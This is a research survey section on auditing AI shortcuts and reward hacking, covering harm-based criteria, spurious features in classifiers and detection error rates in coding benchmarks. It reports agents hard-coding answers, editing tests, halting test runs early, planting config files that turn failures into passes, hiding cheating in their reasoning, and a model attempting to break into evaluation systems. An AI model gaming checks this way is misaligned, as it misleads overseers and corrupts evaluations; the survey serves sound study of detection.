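With β = −5 and a = 1, the total effect is zero only if b = 5, so the program has to add the five points back. An auditor who changed the name but held the rating fixed would find that this program relies on names. The same auditor would find no reliance in a program that ignored names, even though that program would pass on the interviewers' prejudice in full. To measure the harm, the auditor has to change the name before the interview and let the rating change as a result.

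### Harmless shortcuts

Under the harm view, a shortcut can also be acceptable even if no designer wanted it. CelebA, a popular dataset of celebrity faces, has far more blond women than blond men, so classifiers trained on it to recognise hair colour tend to infer the person's gender and use that too. Bell and Wang note that researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, but they consider it unlikely to cause significant representational harm, such as reinforcing a stereotype.

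The published examples are mostly about classifiers, but the agent that searched the web whenever it saw a meaningless label comes close to being an example, since the only obvious harm was the cost of the searches to whoever paid for them.

A shortcut that is harmless in one use may be harmful in another. A classifier that sometimes mislabels blond men's hair colour does little harm when it labels pictures in a photo album. But if police use it to search street footage for a blond male suspect, they may miss him and stop someone else.

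### Who is affected, how badly, and compared with what

An auditor applying the harm criterion has to specify who is affected, because the same classifier can hurt different people depending on how a site uses it. Dixon and colleagues describe three uses of a classifier that gives high toxicity scores to comments containing "gay", whether or not the comments are toxic.

| What the site does | Who loses |
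|---|---|
| Removes comments with high scores | People whose innocent comments contain the word |
| Reviews high-scoring comments first and publishes each one after review | People whose comments do not contain the word, because they wait longer |
| Groups comments for review but publishes them in batches | Possibly no one |

Severity matters too, since delaying a comment briefly does much less harm than deleting it. The auditor also has to say which alternative the rule is being compared with. Deleting every comment that contains "gay" removes 498 toxic comments that would stay up with no moderation, and some of the people they insult might welcome that. But the 370 wrongful deletions are needless if a classifier could catch the same abuse and spare innocent comments.

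Dixon and colleagues built a partial alternative by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, to supply harmless uses of the identity terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. On ordinary comments, the chance that the classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random innocent one fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. On test sentences, the differences in false positive rate between identity terms shrank by 29%, whereas adding random passages didn't shrink them at all. The new classifier still treated the terms unevenly, but it lost so little accuracy that a site would struggle to defend using the old one.

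### Grading agents' shortcuts by severity

Few schemes seem to grade agents' shortcuts by harm, even in work from 2025 and 2026, and several recent ones grade something else.

*Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair faulty systems, has a language model give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, and at least 0.85 as an exploit. An exploit that also wins the reward counts as a successful exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases into four levels by what the agent exploits, such as the program that judges its work or the tests and logs around it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, classifies what agents wrote about those shortcuts. Of 681 runs that two automated judges had labelled as reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful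 strategy in 291 (42.7%).

Suspicion, success and awareness are worth recording, but none of them measures damage. The model that tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems could not reach the top tier of *Incident-Arena* because it won no reward. An agent that replaced a durable repair with a temporary one inside a sandbox could reach that tier, even though this would mainly distort a score, while the attempted break-in might endanger other people's systems.

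### Contested values

A critic can object that people disagree about what counts as harm, so the verdict will depend on who does the audit. For example, an image generator may return mostly women when asked for a nurse and mostly men when asked for a chief executive. Bell and Wang observe that this matches the world as it is, but critics can fairly say it reinforces a stereotype. Whether it is harmful depends partly on whether the pictures should show the world as it is or as it might become.

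Even trained reviewers can disagree about a case that seems simple. Hartmann and a co-author reread a sample of comments that the moderation services had supposedly flagged by mistake. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of the comments to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 9% to 17%.

Defenders of the harm view can reply that Datta and colleagues' division limits the disagreement to whether the use of a proxy is acceptable. Two auditors who differ on that can still agree that a program uses a proxy and on whom it affects. They can also publish the value judgement their verdict depends on, so that a reader who weighs the harms differently can reach a different verdict from the same facts. In the example of the 868 comments, deleting them all does more harm than leaving them up if one wrongful deletion is worse than about 1.35 toxic comments left up.

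### Shortcuts as signs of later harm

A shortcut that does no damage today may still reveal or create a disposition that matters later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Cheating on these practice problems hurt nobody, but models that learned to do it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios where they could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that never learned to cheat did not become worse.

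The effect depended on how the instructions described the cheating. When they called it acceptable during training, the models still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested.

They also used about 56,000 synthetic documents to try to teach the model, before it learned to cheat, that this kind of cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model's statements about the cheating were then favourable, but after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a shortcut is harmless from a model's statement that it is, even if the statement sounds sincere.

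*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that reward hacking on real coding problems led to deceptive behaviour. A small amount of further training on correct code suppressed the misalignment that a model had acquired from training on insecure code, so such misalignment need not be permanent.

These experiments justify counting possible future harm when an agent has learned to get around a check, but they are weaker evidence about other shortcuts. Jose and Stastny's models ended up cheating almost every time by defeating the tests. A classifier that uses gender to guess hair colour isn't getting around a test, and these results give no reason to expect it to go on to do something worse.

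## Whether the line can be drawn without knowing what the designer wanted

Under all four criteria, an auditor needs to know more than how the agent behaved, such as the right action, the conditions of use, the task's purpose or what counts as harm. Whether something is a shortcut might still depend only on the agent and its environment, in which case an auditor could establish it without knowing what the designer wanted. Or it might depend on how the agent's behaviour compares with somebody's expectations, and the auditor would then have to find out whose.

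Bell and Wang think spuriousness is a relation between what a model learns and what its developer wanted, and is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". The developer has some idea of how the model should turn inputs into answers, but conveys it mainly through examples. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of examples perfectly, and the developer has little control over which one training finds. If the cows in the examples stand on grass and the camels on sand, a network that classifies by the ground fits the photographs as well as one that classifies by the animal. The developer calls the first network wrong because it is not what he wanted.

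One of their examples is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in which a person poses with a fish he has caught. Its label is "tench", the species of fish. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so by that standard only the fish is relevant. Someone who wanted to find pictures of fishing trips would want a program to use the angler too.

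### The hospital marker

Their main case is the chest X-ray study in which a metal token showed which hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on new images from both, and on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%).

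The performance measure was AUC, the chance that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined images. Knowing the hospital helps only when the images come from more than one hospital, which probably explains why the network did much better on the combined set than on either half.

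Zech and colleagues saw token detection in a second network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. Bell and Wang's account suggests instead that the pneumonia network had learned to detect the token. The second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It did not need the token, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would therefore not stop a network from recognising the hospital.

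Zech and colleagues provide better evidence that pneumonia networks use the hospital an image came from. They built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. With the same rate at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the combined images from both and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The Indiana scores are imprecise because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the larger gap between combined and Indiana scores under imbalance is hard to explain unless the networks relied on the hospital.

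Bell and Wang's four complaints about the marker (relevance, generalisability, human-likeness and harm) each depend on something different.

The complaint about generalising does not apply if the network will only rank a shared queue of patients from the two original hospitals. Even in Indiana, the network trained on the real data had an AUC about as high as it did within Mount Sinai and higher than it did within NIH. As far as AUC can be compared across hospitals, the network no longer benefited from identifying the hospital but could still read X-rays.

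A physician may well consider how common a disease is among her patients, so the complaint about human-likeness is weaker than it looks. But she would object to a program that inferred this from a token without her knowledge. Whether patients are harmed depends on how the hospitals use the scores. For example, a sick patient at the hospital with less pneumonia might get a lower score and wait longer for treatment.

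Only the objection about relevance applies wherever the network is used, and it depends on assuming that the task is to find signs of disease in the lungs.

A second medical example supports Bell and Wang more strongly. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube. It could then do well on records from many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. An auditor who didn't know that the network was meant to find untreated patients would not discover the fault from good results at a new hospital.

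### Signals that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives strong evidence that careful testing on new data will not always expose unwanted features. This challenges a defender of the objective view who might argue that such features are usually accidents of the training data, so testing will expose them. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alterations change real patterns that networks rely on but people can't see, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as aberrations.

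To test this, they took a photograph of, say, a dog and picked another class, "cat". They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They then labelled it "cat" and added it to a new training set. They did this for every picture, trained a fresh network on the results, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

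One version assigned the new classes at random, and the other used a fixed rule that, for example, relabeled every dog as a "cat".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

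CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The network did far better after training on pictures that a person would consider mislabelled.

The fixed rule gives lower scores but stronger evidence. With random labels, the alterations may have added faint traces of visible features, and another researcher obtained a little accuracy from such traces. Under the fixed rule, a dog's visible shape reliably predicted the label "cat". A network that learned from shape would have labeled ordinary dogs as cats, so the accuracy must have come from something else.

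These hidden patterns predict the right answer on photographs outside the training set, so they are not just accidents of that set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical response, accepts this conclusion. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw, so some of what misleads networks may be less alien to people than it seems.

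The patterns are still unwanted in many uses, because an attacker can reverse what they indicate without visibly changing the picture. Nothing in the training data steers a network away from them. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They do not claim that all adversarial examples rely on such patterns, and they cite a researcher who built some that contain no useful pattern.

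An auditor who tests only features that people can name will miss these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model that relies on these patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

They give a formal definition that separates fragile features from robust ones. Let y be the correct label, written as +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the feature's value for input x:

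usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all permitted alterations δ

A feature is useful but not robust if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is negative. If a feature has a usefulness of 0.5 and an attacker can shift its value by at most 0.1, its robust usefulness is 0.4, so it is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.6, its robust usefulness is −0.1, so it is not robust. Anyone can do this calculation, but a person first has to decide which alterations to permit. Ilyas and colleagues usually permit small changes to the pixels, because people barely notice them.

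### Definitions based on conflicts, causes and deployment

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* offers a definition that compares two features by looking at pairs of examples on which they conflict. For features A and B,

S(A) = average of (same answer − same label), over pairs where A differs and B does not

S(B) = average of (same answer − same label), over pairs where B differs and A does not

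Here "same answer" is 1 if the model gives both examples the same answer and 0 if it doesn't, and "same label" works likewise for the correct labels. A is a shortcut relative to B if S(A) is less than S(B), and

shortcut bias = (S(B) − S(A)) / 2

For example, suppose a network has to classify red and green digits as low or high but uses only colour. It gives different answers for a red 2 and a green 3, although their labels are the same, so S(colour) is 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer for a red 2 and a red 7, although their labels differ, so S(digit) is 1 − 0 = 1. Colour is therefore a shortcut relative to the digit, with the maximum bias of 1.

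If someone relabels the same pictures by colour, the network that goes by colour has a bias of 0, while one that perfectly separates low digits from high ones has a bias of 1, with the digit as its shortcut. The definition calls a feature "core" if it groups the examples exactly as the correct labels do, so choosing the labels determines the core feature.

Part of what people mean by a shortcut does not depend on what the designer wanted. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* describes shortcuts as features that are both easy to learn and wrong. In its images of coloured digits, colour accounts for 25.4% of the variation, while the division into low and high digits accounts for 16.6%, and the network learns colour first. An auditor can measure such differences without deciding which feature is wrong.

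The paper uses game theory only to analyse training, treating the training examples as players that push the network towards one feature or the other. Under its assumptions, training on all the examples at once eventually favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. This analysis may help explain how a network comes to rely on colour, but it assumes that colour is the wrong feature.

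The definition has a further limit as an audit tool. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* proves that a shortcut relative to the core feature exists whenever a model gets some examples right and others wrong. The proof constructs a feature from the model's own answers, so it applies even if the mistakes follow no recognisable pattern. An auditor who reports only that some shortcut exists has therefore shown only that the model makes mistakes, and still needs to name a specific feature and test it.

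The definition is also limited because it requires pairs on which the features conflict. Such pairs are rare in standard Pong because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely. An auditor can create more by changing how the opponent moves, but must then decide which changes are fair.

The causal definitions require a similar decision. In the approach of Arjovsky and colleagues, as Bell and Wang describe it, a correlation should hold under "valid interventions", which change how the data arise without changing the outcome. To apply this test, someone has to define the outcome. In the X-ray study, a program labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had raised it only as a possibility. The other two sources used stricter labels.

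Suppose a patient had the same X-ray at Mount Sinai instead of NIH. Her lungs would be the same, but the label might change from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia". If the outcome is the disease, changing the hospital is a valid intervention and the hospital is a shortcut. If the outcome is the label, the hospital helps to cause it. An auditor who treats a dataset's labels as the truth has already chosen the label as the outcome, perhaps without noticing.

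Deployment-based definitions require a person to choose the range of conditions. Bell and Wang point out that even requiring an image classifier to handle "natural" changes doesn't settle whether it should work on pictures from another city or another continent. They mention a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that parties with different interests, including the intended users, should define the tests. That would at least keep the developer from choosing only conditions where the model does well.

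### What an auditor can find from the reward alone

All these definitions need a person's input, but two auditors who agree on the labels and the range of situations should find the same shortcut bias. Similarly, two mechanics who know the legal limit for tyre wear can measure the tread and should agree on whether a car's tyre is too worn to drive on, even though legislators chose that limit. Bell and Wang are right that the verdict depends partly on somebody's expectations, but "in the eye of the beholder" understates how much of the rest anyone can check.

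An auditor can sometimes find a shortcut without asking what the designer wanted. In a game, the environment supplies a reward, so the auditor can change the game and see whether the agent still earns it. An auditor who knew only that coins bring reward in CoinRun could have found that the agent ignored them once they were no longer at the end of the level. From the score in Pong, an auditor would also have seen that the agent depended on the opponent's paddle. This method finds only shortcuts that reduce the agent's reward in the changed conditions.

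An auditor cannot detect exploitation this way, because an exploiting agent still gets the reward, like the delivery driver who unplugs his sensor. The auditor also needs some account of what the reward was for, whether from the designer, the agent's users or the people it affects.

### Four cases under the four criteria

The table applies the four criteria to four cases: an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, an agent that copies a bug fix from a later version of the code, a network that uses the hospital marker to predict pneumonia, and a toxicity classifier that raises its score when a comment mentions a minority group.

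The fix copied from the later version passes the causal test because that version would have contained a different repair if the bug had needed one. A fuel gauge passes for the same reason, since its reading would be different if the fuel level were. The verdict on the hospital marker assumes that the outcome is the disease, not the label.

A dagger (†) marks a verdict that conflicts with the causal verdict in the same row. Facts about use and purpose could resolve the conflicts over the paddle and the copied fix. Resolving the conflict over the marker may also require judging how to weigh missed cases against better overall ranking. For group mentions, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how many insults a site should leave up to avoid removing one innocent comment.

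| Case | Stability under intervention | Deployment conditions | Designer intent | Harm | What would resolve the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's paddle | Not legitimate: hiding it does not change the right move | Legitimate if every opponent follows the ball † | Legitimate if the aim was only to win the standard game † | Legitimate: it hurts nobody † | Which opponents the agent will meet, and whether the score should measure skill beyond this game |
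| Looked-up code fix | Legitimate: the copied code repairs the bug | Not legitimate for new bugs, which have no published fix † | Not legitimate: the test was meant to measure the agent's own repairs † | Legitimate unless someone relies on the inflated score | Whether the score should predict work on new bugs, or a user just wants this one fixed |
| Hospital marker | Not legitimate: moving the token does not change the lungs | Legitimate for a shared queue from the two original hospitals † | Not legitimate if the network was meant to judge only the lungs | Not legitimate if sick patients wait longer because of it | Where the network will run, and how many cases it would miss at each hospital with and without the marker |
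| Group mentions | Not legitimate: naming another group does not make a harmless comment abusive | Legitimate if it lowers the total number of errors † | Not legitimate: the site wants to remove abuse, not mentions of a group | Not legitimate: members of the group lose innocent comments | How many innocent comments each group loses, and how much a wrongful deletion counts against an insult left up |

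## How often audits mistake legitimate behaviour for exploitation

Auditors who agree on a criterion can still misapply it to individual runs. When exploitation is rare enough, even an accurate audit is wrong about most of the runs it flags, because it checks far more legitimate runs than exploitative ones.

Suppose an agent exploits its reward in 10 of 1,000 runs, and an audit catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate runs. It catches nine exploits and also flags about 49 of the 990 legitimate runs. Only nine of its 58 or so flags, or 15%, are correct. In general,

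share of flags that are correct = (c × b) / (c × b + w × (1 − b))

where b is the share of runs that are exploits, c is the share of exploits the audit catches, and w is the share of legitimate runs it wrongly flags. People use "false positive rate" both for w and for the share of flags that are wrong. Here those are 5% and 85%, so a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge an accused agent.

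Real exploits can be rarer than in this example. CAISI found exploit rates of 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. Only about 5% of the same audit's flags would be correct at the Cybench rate, compared with nearly half at the CVE-Bench rate.

An audit whose flags are right 15% of the time is still a good way to choose what to read. Someone who reads the 58 flagged runs will find nine of the ten exploits for about 6% of the work of reading everything. But if the auditor publishes the share of flagged runs as the agent's exploitation rate, the published figure will be almost six times too high. An auditor who knows c and w can correct it:

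b = (share of runs flagged − w) / (c − w)

With 5.85% of runs flagged, this gives 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. When exploits are rare, small errors in w change the result a lot. If w were 4%, the same number of flags would imply a rate of 2.2%. Auditors therefore need to measure w carefully, but few of them do so.

### Three detectors on the same coding problems

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating. They gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder with some of the tests and a script to run them, and it could edit both. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents.

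The first detector flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The second flagged any agent that edited or deleted the test files. The third was a language-model judge that read the problem and the final program. People then reviewed the flagged cases and counted a run as reward hacking if the agent had hard-coded answers or modified the tests. They classed "heuristic" solutions separately. One solved small inputs correctly and printed 0 for all larger ones, because 0 was usually right.

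The table gives counts for the 462 runs, worked out from the published percentages where necessary.

| Detector | Flags on runs that were not reward hacking | Reward hacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 (4 honest solutions, 3 heuristic ones) | 7 of 14 |
| Changes to test files | 5 (files deleted after the tests had passed) | 13 of 14 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 3 | 2 |

A legitimate program can fail a held-out test for ordinary reasons. The detector flagged four legitimate solutions, which were about 1% of the legitimate runs but 29% of its flags. Three used a correct but slow method and couldn't finish the largest test, which happened to be held out, within the six-second limit. The fourth didn't handle an unusual case.

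Each of the four failed just one held-out test, so an auditor who required two failures would have cleared them all, but would also have missed some exploits. Agents often combine a real method with hard-coded answers, which lets them pass most held-out tests. Even with a threshold of one failure, four of the reward hacks passed every test. Another three failed the visible tests, so the detector did not check them.

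The check for changed files did worst. It missed 13 of the 14 reward hacks, in which agents hard-coded answers without touching a test. It flagged six runs, all by Gemini. Five were for deletions, where Gemini seems to have been cleaning up after itself. In the sixth, the only one that Gabor and colleagues counted as a reward hack, Gemini had removed the time limit from the test script, but its program was correct and worked with the original script. An auditor who reserves "exploitation" for runs that fail or bypass the purpose of the task could reasonably reject all six flags.

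GPT-5 was the best of the three judges. Two of its three false positives were programs that calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places the tests expected. The third was a heuristic solution. Both of its misses came from one problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 did not have access to the tests, so a program written to match the wrong answer may have looked like an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues give its miss rate as 16.7%, which implies 12 reward hacks, but their breakdown by agent adds up to 14.

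All these miss rates are probably too low. People reviewed only 27 cases by hand and, apart from some spot checks, assumed that the unflagged runs were legitimate. An exploit that every detector missed would count as a legitimate run correctly left unflagged.

Programming contest solutions are also easy to judge, because each problem is short and each solution is one file. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found that on METR's longer tasks a GPT-5 judge also missed 16.7% of exploits, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of legitimate runs. METR had found 18 cases of reward hacking in 789 runs of GPT-5. At those error rates, a judge would flag about 50 of the 789 runs, 15 of them correctly.

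Some of the difference may come from how each judge treats heuristic solutions. GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking in the strict sense, but 25.3% when it also counted heuristic solutions. The code that prints 0 for every large input is a poor solution, but it may be the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve. The additional runs are false positives if the auditor regards a best effort as legitimate.

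Published exploitation rates are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the detection method is. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests on 5% of a set of coding tasks and triggered a classifier on 14%. Gabor and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave no data on the accuracy of either method. The classifier may have caught exploits that the tests missed, or it may have flagged legitimate work.

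### Faulty tests

If a test is wrong, an audit can flag an agent for exploitation even though its program is correct. A faulty test can also push an agent into behaviour that looks like exploitation by leaving it no honest way to pass.

Nine of the problems each agent faced in *EVILGENIE* had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. One of these problems asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition. For the simplest input, the first number could be any positive whole number, but the test accepted only 20250126. The agents hard-coded answers in nine of their 27 attempts at the flawed problems. Those nine attempts made up most of the 14 reward hacks, although the flawed problems were only about 6% of the set.

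Well-known benchmarks have the same fault, including SWE-bench Verified, even though three experts vetted each of its 500 problems before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

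In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct program need not have. In one problem, the task is to make a diagramming tool display type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct program that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check that three faults are fixed. A further 5.1% had different flaws.

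OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is already 16% of the benchmark's 500. Suppose an agent wrote correct programs for all 500 and the tests rejected half of those 82. An audit that treated every rejection as exploitation would wrongly flag 8% of the agent's runs.

Passing a faulty test can also look suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included roughly when the software had introduced the parameter and a remark that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI attributes this to release notes in the model's training data. An auditor might instead accuse the agent of reading the hidden tests during the run, which would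 be a false positive. The score is still unreliable, however, and NIST does not limit cheating to breaking rules.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each of these and judged 249 (34.1% of the benchmark) to be broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

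Some of those tests covered too little and let incomplete repairs pass, so an audit that relies on them will miss exploits. The engineers chose poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks; in the agent-assisted review, the figure was 4.1%. Before testing any agent, an auditor can check whether the tests are too strict or too weak by running them on several correct programs written by different people and on some deliberately incomplete ones.

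### Requiring a mechanism as well as a failed test

An auditor can reduce false positives by requiring two kinds of evidence. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) did this when studying whether coding agents pick up cheating from one another. The study's default evaluator had three known weaknesses. A program could stop the test run early and report success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that turns reported failures into passes. The strict evaluator blocked all three by running the program separately and comparing its answers as text.

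They counted a submission as a confirmed reward hack only if

- the code contained one of the three mechanisms,
- it passed the default evaluator, and
- it failed the strict evaluator.

The combined rule requires both that the audit find the mechanism in the code and that the submission fail only the strict evaluator. Each sign can also appear in legitimate work. Suspicious code may never run, or may make no difference because the solution is correct, and a program can fail the strict evaluator for reasons unrelated to cheating. The combined rule therefore mistakes legitimate behaviour for exploitation only when harmless suspicious code and an unrelated failure occur in the same submission.

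Requiring two checks to agree before flagging a run reduces false alarms. Suppose each check catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate runs, and their errors are independent. Only 0.25% of legitimate runs would then be wrongly flagged by both. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with ten exploits, an audit that required both checks to agree would catch about eight exploits and raise two or three false alarms, so 77% of its flags would be correct instead of 15%. The gain is smaller if the same unusual but legitimate programs tend to trigger both checks.

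Hu and colleagues reviewed 400 confirmed cases by hand, half with early stopping and half with the configuration file, and agreed with the label in every case. If the sample is representative, fewer than 0.75% of such labels are wrong, with 95% confidence. They did not include the third mechanism in this check or measure how many exploits the rule missed.

The rule misses some exploits. The strict evaluator uses the same test inputs as the default one, so a program that hard-codes the expected answers passes both. Hu and colleagues note that two of their four trained models passed the strict evaluator mainly this way. Held-out tests would catch many of those programs. The rule also excludes cases where an agent plants one of the mechanisms in a correct solution. That is reasonable when counting failed work that earned reward, but an auditor who wants to know what the agent will try should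 record those cases separately.

Requiring an admission in the agent's written reasoning would be a worse second condition, because it would miss many real cases. The reasoning hid the cheating or presented it as legitimate in nearly all confirmed reward hacks by two of the models, and in about 30% of those by the other two.

Hu and colleagues also had other language models approve or reject each submission. These models blocked most of the cheating, but even those that let almost none through rejected some genuine solutions. Most of them accepted more cheating when told the submission had passed the default tests. An auditor who wants an independent opinion should therefore withhold the original score from the model.

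### Several reviewers and a human check

The two-part rule works only if the auditor already knows which mechanisms to look for. When CAISI searched its old logs, it also had to find cheating that nobody had catalogued.

CAISI gives each log to three different models, along with a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark and a category for anything else. For each kind, the instructions include examples of what to count and what to leave out. The models also get the score and, where available, the intended solution. Each model returns its reasons, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reports a detection only if the average confidence is at least 5.

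CAISI arrived at this design by deliberately starting with too many false positives. Early reviewers flagged every internet search, for example, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the results and wrote narrower rules. It chose this order because people can discard false alarms, but they won't see a kind of cheating that the reviewers never flag.

On hacking puzzles, where the agent has to find a secret piece of text, reviewers became much more reliable once they could read the puzzle authors' explanations of the intended solution. Puzzle authors hide the text in many odd places, and without the explanations reviewers often mistook a legitimate discovery for a lucky shortcut. The same information could cause false positives elsewhere, if a reviewer treats a good solution as cheating because the task's authors had not thought of it. The examples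 of what to leave out help to prevent this, but only for alternatives that someone has already noticed.

Averaging the models' confidence scores helps protect an agent from being wrongly flagged by one overconfident model, but it can also overrule a model that is right. If one model gives a confidence of 10 and the other two give 2, the average is 4.7 and CAISI does not report the case. This matters most for cheating that is hard to recognise, because there may be only one model that recognises it.

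The human check is the main safeguard against false positives. It covered the successful cases, but CAISI does not say it covered the failed attempts, which it found to be far more common. All 14 models it tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret text without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. CAISI counts these guesses as attempted cheating, although a human contestant with time left might well guess too.

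CAISI gives no error rates for this process. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged logs contains a missed exploit, people would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged logs and find no exploits.

### Looking inside the model

The error rates given so far come from checks on what agents did or produced. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that is closer to a feature-level audit because it reads the internal activations of a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training, and the language model can learn to raise its score by flattering the user or padding its answers.

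One study trained two programs against each other. A "Hacker" wrote answers meant to score highly and escape detection, while an "Auditor" learned to tell these exploits from genuine answers. The Auditor was then tested on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with high scores. The reward model's average scores for the two groups were 0.91 and 0.89, so they barely helped to tell them apart. The Auditor's average confidence that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34.

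The first two columns below give error rates for one of the language models they trained. The last column gives the AUC they report elsewhere, which here is the chance that the Auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit.

| Kind of exploit | Genuine answers wrongly flagged | Exploits missed | Lowest AUC these rates allow | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 6.8% | 8.6% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
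| Padding | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Cheating on code tests | 5.6% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The error rates and AUCs cannot come from the same answers. For flattery, the Auditor classifies 93.2% of genuine answers and 91.4% of exploits correctly. In a random pair of one genuine answer and one exploit, it therefore classifies both correctly 0.932 × 0.914 = 85% of the time, and whenever it does, it also ranks them correctly. The AUC must then be at least 0.85, but Beigi and colleagues report 0.82. The lower AUCs suggest that the Auditor makes more mistakes on some other set of answers than its error rates imply.

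How they chose the labels matters as well. The genuine answers were ones that people had preferred in the original data, and the researchers checked them against a separate measure for each task. To pick exploits for training, they gave each of the Hacker's answers a suspicion score:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

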